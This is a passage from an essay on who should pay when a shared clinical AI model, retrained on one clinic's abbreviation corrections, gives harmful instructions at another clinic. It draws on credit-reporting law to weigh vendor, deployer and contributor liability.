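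|---|---|---|
| Supplier, such as a bank | Not to report what it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is wrong; to investigate disputes that the bureau passes on | Clinic A |
| Credit bureau | To use reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy"; to recheck disputed items, normally within 30 days, and delete what it can't verify | Vendor |
| User, such as another lender | To have a lawful reason for obtaining a report; to tell people when a report counted against them and which bureau supplied it | Clinic B |

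A consumer generally cannot sue a bank just for supplying a wrong figure to a credit bureau, although regulators can act. The consumer can sue if the bureau passes on a dispute and the bank fails to investigate it properly. Under a similar rule, other customers generally could not sue clinic A over its corrections until someone questioned them, and the clinic would then have to answer. An email asking what "DC" meant at clinic A would have explained the problem.

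But a credit bureau keeps separate records, each with its supplier's name on it, so it can find and delete a disputed item. A vendor that has trained a model on a correction can't simply find and delete it in the weights. Credit law also assumes that a fact that is true when the bank reports it will still be true when a lender reads it. Clinic A's corrections would have passed any test of accuracy, because "DC" does mean "discharge" there. A similar law for shared models would have to require vendors to record where a correction applies as well as whether it is right.

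### Vendor, deployer, contributor or all three?

The case for holding the vendor responsible is that its choices created the danger. It decided to train on the corrections, give the same weights to clinics that might write differently, and release the result. It could instead have kept clinic A's meaning in a private fine-tune.

The vendor can also prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose 2,000 clinics use the tool, and an update gives each of them a 1 in 2,000 chance of an injury that costs $400,000. The expected cost is $200 per clinic and $400,000 in total. If testing an update for conflicting abbreviations costs $5,000, no single clinic has a financial reason to do it, but a vendor that had to pay for the injuries would. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament whom Stanciuc quotes, compares AI to an exploding phone charger, for which nobody doubts that the manufacturer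 should pay.

A charger works the same way in every house, but the vendor doesn't know how each clinic's doctors write. If it had to pay for all the harm, clinics would have less reason to check the sheets or tell the vendor about their doctors' habits. The vendor might also stop learning from customers, and clinic A's patients would then keep receiving wrong instructions. These are good reasons to leave clinic B with some responsibility, but they don't excuse the vendor from testing for a hazard it could have anticipated.

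Clinic B chose to use the tool for medical instructions, had the doctor's note and was the last party that could have caught the error. The patient also trusted the clinic and had probably never heard of the vendor. But clinic B could not see that the model had changed. The nurse had come to trust the tool after months of good results, which came from a version that had since been replaced. It is fair to hold a clinic responsible for skipping checks it promised to make, but it would be unreasonable to expect a small clinic to retest the whole model after every unannounced update.

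Clinic A should answer if it acted knowingly or carelessly. An employee who deliberately taught the model dangerous instructions would deserve no protection, and a clinic whose staff approved every sheet unread, knowing that the vendor trained on their approvals, would have little excuse. If clinic A was not at fault, making it pay would punish it for useful work. An article on AIhub argues that people who correct AI systems already prevent many failures without credit and are blamed when something goes wrong. If corrections could lead to lawsuits from strangers, clinic A's lawyers would tell its staff to stop making them. Clinic A also gained nothing from clinic B's use of the model, whereas the landlords in the RealPage case allegedly expected to benefit from one another's data.

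A shared scheme would divide the cost among all three. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. In the clinic case, this would put most of the cost on the vendor, some on clinic B and probably none on clinic A. The principle is attractive, but the patient could wait years while the three parties argued over their shares, using training records that only the vendor holds. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the problem of many hands has led some people to argue for strict liability, which avoids the dispute over shares by making one party pay without proof of fault.

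The two approaches can work together if the law separates compensating the patient from dividing the cost. The vendor would first compensate her in full for what its model had learned to do. It could then recover a share from clinic B for the skipped check, or from a contributor if it could prove that the contributor had acted knowingly or carelessly. The EU's directive comes close to this for physical injuries, but contracts between businesses can still move the cost back to the clinic. The law could close that gap by limiting such contract terms, at least for harm caused by an update that the customer did not ask for and could not refuse. The vendor would still pay for some mistakes that were not really its own, and would raise prices for all its customers to cover them. But it would have a strong reason to record whose corrections went into each version, because without those records it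 could not recover anything from anyone else.
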